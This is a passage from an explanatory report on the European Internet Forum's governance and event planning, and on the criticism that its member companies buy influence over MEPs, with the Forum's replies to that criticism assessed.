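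Fabrizio Porrino of ServiceNow and Sofía Trénor of Amazon, two of the eight company representatives, had gone by January 2026. Eduardo Lanza of Telefónica had joined, apparently leaving one company seat empty. Porrino and Trénor may have left very early or never taken their seats, because eco Association (2024) counted only six company representatives in an April 2024 press release.

When a Board member leaves early, the Board can appoint a replacement, whom the next General Assembly must confirm. Under the by-laws, the Board must start with the highest-ranked unsuccessful candidate from the last election. No company candidate lost in 2024, so the chair would have had to ask the companies for a new name.

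In 2026 four associations competed for one vacant Associate seat on the Board: IFPI, CCIA, ITI and DIGITALEUROPE. The result does not appear to be public. All four represent businesses, so the contest could not have added a consumer or civil liberties group. If DIGITALEUROPE won, Cisco would be represented on the Board both directly and through an association it belongs to.

The winner would complete the current term, which ends in 2027. The by-laws recommend that Board members serve no more than two terms. The representatives of Qualcomm, Orange and Microsoft were seeking a second term in 2024, according to their statements on the European Internet Forum's candidate page. If the Forum follows its recommendation, all three should step down in 2027, although their companies could nominate someone else.

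### How members plan an event

Any member can suggest a topic. The Steering Committee chooses the topics, formats and approximate dates, and members who want to help with a particular event then form an organising committee. The first MEP to volunteer normally leads it, and the first company or association to volunteer coordinates it.

The committee should hold its first call at least four weeks before the event and finish the programme at least two weeks before. Its members suggest speakers, and the leading MEP must approve the coordinator's draft introduction. The Forum's staff send the invitations and make the practical arrangements.

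The coordinator has no formal power over the panel but may still influence it considerably. A busy MEP who receives a sensible list of speakers and a competent introduction has little reason to start again. The by-laws recommend at most three guest speakers for a 90-minute debate, so one suggested speaker can change the panel's balance. Giving the job to the first volunteer also favours organisations with staff in Brussels who can respond quickly.

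Members of the Governing Board and the Steering Committee must abstain from decisions in which they have a conflict of interest. The guidelines for organising committees contain no such rule, so a company could coordinate a debate about a law that would regulate it. Other members can follow the preparations in a members-only online forum, but the public cannot see who suggested which speaker.

### The criticism that companies are buying access

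Corporate Europe Observatory is the main critic to name the Forum. In 2015 it called the Forum one of several controversial forums and accused it of facilitating the "undue influence" of large digital companies. It listed Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Vodafone, Nokia and Disney among the Forum's corporate backers.

Corporate Europe Observatory's evidence that such groups affect legislation comes from other forums. In 2011, for example, it reported that MEPs in the European Parliamentary Financial Services Forum had proposed changes to a money-laundering law in 2005 that were almost identical to drafts from a banking trade group, many of whose members also belonged to that forum. The Observatory gives no comparable example for the European Internet Forum. That does not rule out influence, which would be hard to trace if a debate changed an MEP's view of a law without supplying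 the wording of an amendment.

Some MEPs have accepted part of the criticism. Wolf Klinz, who co-chaired the financial services forum, told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2009 that "broad lobbying" took place there, but added that MEPs defended their own interests as legislators. Mario David, then a vice-president of the European People's Party, argued that lobbying through such forums was more transparent than ordinary lobbying. Neither was speaking specifically about the European Internet Forum.

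In a more recent criticism from Transparency International EU, Schmoland objects to lobby organisations that have sitting MEPs on their legal boards, such as the Kangaroo Group. She does not mention the European Internet Forum, and her objection does not apply to it because it bans MEPs from its Governing Board. But that ban leaves legal control entirely to people whom the paying members nominate. Schmoland also recommends that the Parliament ban MEPs from taking part, paid or unpaid, in organisations that seek to influence EU policy. That could cover the Forum's Steering Committee, depending on how the Parliament defined such organisations.

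Contexte's *In the "Fora" of the European Parliament* (2025) covers the internet forum, along with the food and energy forums. It reports that NGOs question how these groups are run, while the groups' members describe them as places to exchange views.

Other work covers technology lobbying in general. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *The Lobby Network* (2021) argues that large digital companies have disproportionate access to policymakers. *Platform lobbying*, an academic article on the EU's Digital Services Act, says that research on business power treats direct contact with decision-makers as the key strategy. The Forum offers companies such contact, but in a group that may include their competitors and critics.

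The largest companies hardly need the Forum to meet MEPs. In the first half of 2025, Big Tech companies held an average of two meetings with MEPs every working day, according to *Innovation or irrelevance*, an analysis by SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that studies multinationals. The Forum may make more difference to a company with a smaller Brussels team. It offers the largest companies a debate led by an MEP, which may carry more weight than an event of their own.

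Corporate Europe Observatory's 2015 complaint that no rules at all applied to unofficial groups of MEPs is now partly out of date. In September 2023 the European Parliament voted 505 to 93 to make these groups declare the support they receive and stop using its name or logo, according to its *EP Rules of Procedure* (2023). The Parliament still does not collect information on who belongs to them, but the European Internet Forum publishes its members' names voluntarily.

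### How well the Forum's replies answer the criticism

The Forum's first reply is that it takes no position and represents no specific interest, so a company cannot buy the Forum's endorsement with its fee. This policy does not stop members from promoting their own positions at events or influencing which subjects MEPs discuss.

Some of the companies' representatives see the Forum as influential. In her 2024 election statement, Scozzaro Ferrazzini called it "by far the most influential voice" in Brussels debates about digital policy. Chris Gow of Cisco wanted the Parliament and digital stakeholders to "jointly drive the public policy agenda". Both were asking other members for votes and may have exaggerated, but neither described the Forum as merely a place to learn.

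The Forum also points out that its MEPs come from different political groups. The 56 listed in November 2026 were:

- 22 from the Socialists and Democrats
- 16 from the European People's Party
- 9 from Renew Europe
- 5 from the European Conservatives and Reformists
- 3 from the Greens/European Free Alliance
- 1 from Patriots for Europe.

No one from The Left was on the list. All ten MEPs on the Steering Committee in January 2026 came from the three largest groups on the list. The by-laws require an "appropriate balance" between the Parliament's main groups.

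This range makes it difficult for one party to use the Forum for its own purposes. It protects much less against a bias towards industry, because MEPs from every group hear from the same paying members. It may even make membership more valuable to companies. The 56 include Andreas Schwab, Christel Schaldemose and Brando Benifei, who led or jointly led the Parliament's work on the Digital Markets Act, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act respectively.

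The Forum bars individual members from sponsoring events, and it does not normally pay for MEPs' travel or accommodation. The travel rule also covers assistants. MEPs may bring only one assistant and cannot normally bring relatives. The Governing Board approves any payment for travel or hotels, so the paying members' representatives decide when to make exceptions.

The rule applies only to the Forum's own spending and does not limit what others may offer. In 2026 the Forum took five MEPs to Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, three of whom had been on the Steering Committee that January. It thanked GSMA, which runs the event, for its "hospitality", a word that could cover anything from entrance passes to meals or hotel rooms. Even if the MEPs' own travel budgets covered the flights and hotels, the industry still had their attention during the visit.

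### What equal fees prevent

Every large company pays the same fee, so none can buy a higher class of membership or more votes. One standard fee is less than 2 per cent of the Forum's income, on the earlier estimates, so a company that threatened to leave over a debate it disliked would have little leverage. If ten large companies left together, the Forum would lose between 15 and 19 per cent of its income, and the Board would have to take their complaint much more seriously.

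Equal fees do not limit the influence of interests that most of the paying members share. The companies disagree on some issues. Telecoms operators, for example, have argued that large online services should help pay for networks. But nearly all the companies would benefit from lower compliance costs or later deadlines, and if they all agreed in a debate, their agreement could look like a consensus among very different organisations.

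In May 2021 the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think-tank, held a discussion with Apple on how the Digital Markets Act would affect small businesses. SOMO found no Apple speaker on the programme, but two of the organisations on the panel, Allied for Startups and ACT, received funding from Apple. Both told SOMO that their funders do not control their positions. The European Internet Forum's rules would prevent Apple from sponsoring such an event, but they would not stop a member from suggesting the same speakers.

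The leading MEP can correct this by inviting a critic, who need not be a member. MEPs and non-industry members can also propose subjects that the companies would rather avoid. Whether they do so often enough depends more on their time and interest than on the fees. A count of who coordinated and spoke at each debate over several years would be better evidence of the companies' influence than the fee schedule.
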